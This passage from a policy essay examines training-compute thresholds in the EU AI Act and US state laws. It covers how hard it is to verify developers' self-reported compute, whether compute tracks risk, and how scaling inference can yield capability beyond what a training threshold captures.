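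No regime yet uses any of these checks routinely. Ansari compared the EU, the United States and the UK in April 2026 and found that all three relied on developers' self-reported compute figures. None had an independent technical way to check whether a figure was accurate or whether a developer had left out a training run. For the United States, the comparison covers the revoked executive order, but California's statute does not provide for such a check either.

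Illinois comes closest with its yearly audits. The early text of the bill gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, and forbids financial ties between auditor and developer. But the auditors check whether a large frontier developer complies with its duties. A company that estimates its largest model at 9 x 10^25 FLOP is not a frontier developer, so it never has to hire an auditor. The audits would therefore miss the error that matters most for a threshold, which is an estimate that wrongly falls below it.

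From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered and whether developers can tell before they start training. A fixed compute threshold helps developers tell in advance, but coverage is hard for outsiders to verify as long as the records stay with the developer.

### Whether training compute tracks risk

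An accurate compute figure is useful to a regulator only if it indicates the model's risk. Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues that it often does not. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the case: the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, risk does not rise steadily with compute, and thresholds do not account for improvements made after training. Better methods also let later models do more with the same compute, so the capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to changes every year. Puri's finding that much smaller models could reach the same benchmark score after a year supports this.

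Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy, but defend it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. It correlates with capability, developers can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Heim and Koessler would then use model evaluations and risk assessments, not the compute threshold alone, to decide which safeguards a model needs.

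Much of the disagreement depends on how a law uses its compute threshold. The AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP roughly as Heim and Koessler recommend. A provider can contest the presumption that applies above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The state laws classify a foundation model as a frontier model solely by whether it exceeds 10^26 operations, regardless of its capabilities. Hooker's objection therefore applies more strongly to the state laws, although California's yearly review could lead to a better definition.

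The errors already described also affect the filter. If a threshold only prompts a closer look, wrongly placing a model above it adds some time and paperwork, but wrongly placing one below it may mean the model gets no closer look. This is a reason to set the threshold somewhat lower than the compute level at which regulators expect serious risks to begin.

Inference poses a harder problem for Heim and Koessler's defence. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing a training threshold. Three of them are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model. Rules on what to count can deal with these, and the Commission's rule on existing weights already does so in part. The fourth is to use far more compute at inference, which no counting rule can capture because it adds nothing to training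 compute.

Ord argues that rapid growth in inference at deployment would undermine governance based on training-compute thresholds, because a model's abilities would depend on how much its users spent on running it. By the rule of thumb he cites, ten times more inference improves a model about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. A model trained with 2 x 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's threshold, could therefore perform like one trained with 1.8 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26 FLOP if it were run with 100 times the usual inference.

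In Ansari's more extreme example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP achieves a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training by using more compute at inference. By Ord's rule, this would take between 100 and about 16,000 times as much inference. A 100-fold increase is realistic for a valuable task, but a 16,000-fold increase would be too expensive for most uses. How far inference weakens the thresholds therefore depends on the task and how much the user is willing to pay.

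Ord treats inference during training as a separate case with less certain effects. If a developer has a model generate long answers and then trains a new model on them, some of the inference goes into producing the new model. The Commission's cumulative total includes compute for private synthetic data, so this kind of scaling can still push a model over its threshold. The total excludes compute that users consume after release.

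Ansari's September 2026 survey of the AI Act, the revoked American order and the UK's non-statutory code found no duty tied to inference compute. The state laws don't tie duties to it either. California requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A threshold for inference would need a different unit. A running total of compute grows with the number of users, so a popular small model would pass the threshold while a far more capable one with few customers might not. Compute per request is closer to what Ord is concerned about. But users can often raise it by asking for longer reasoning, and enforcing a limit would mean monitoring individual requests, which intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording one training run does.
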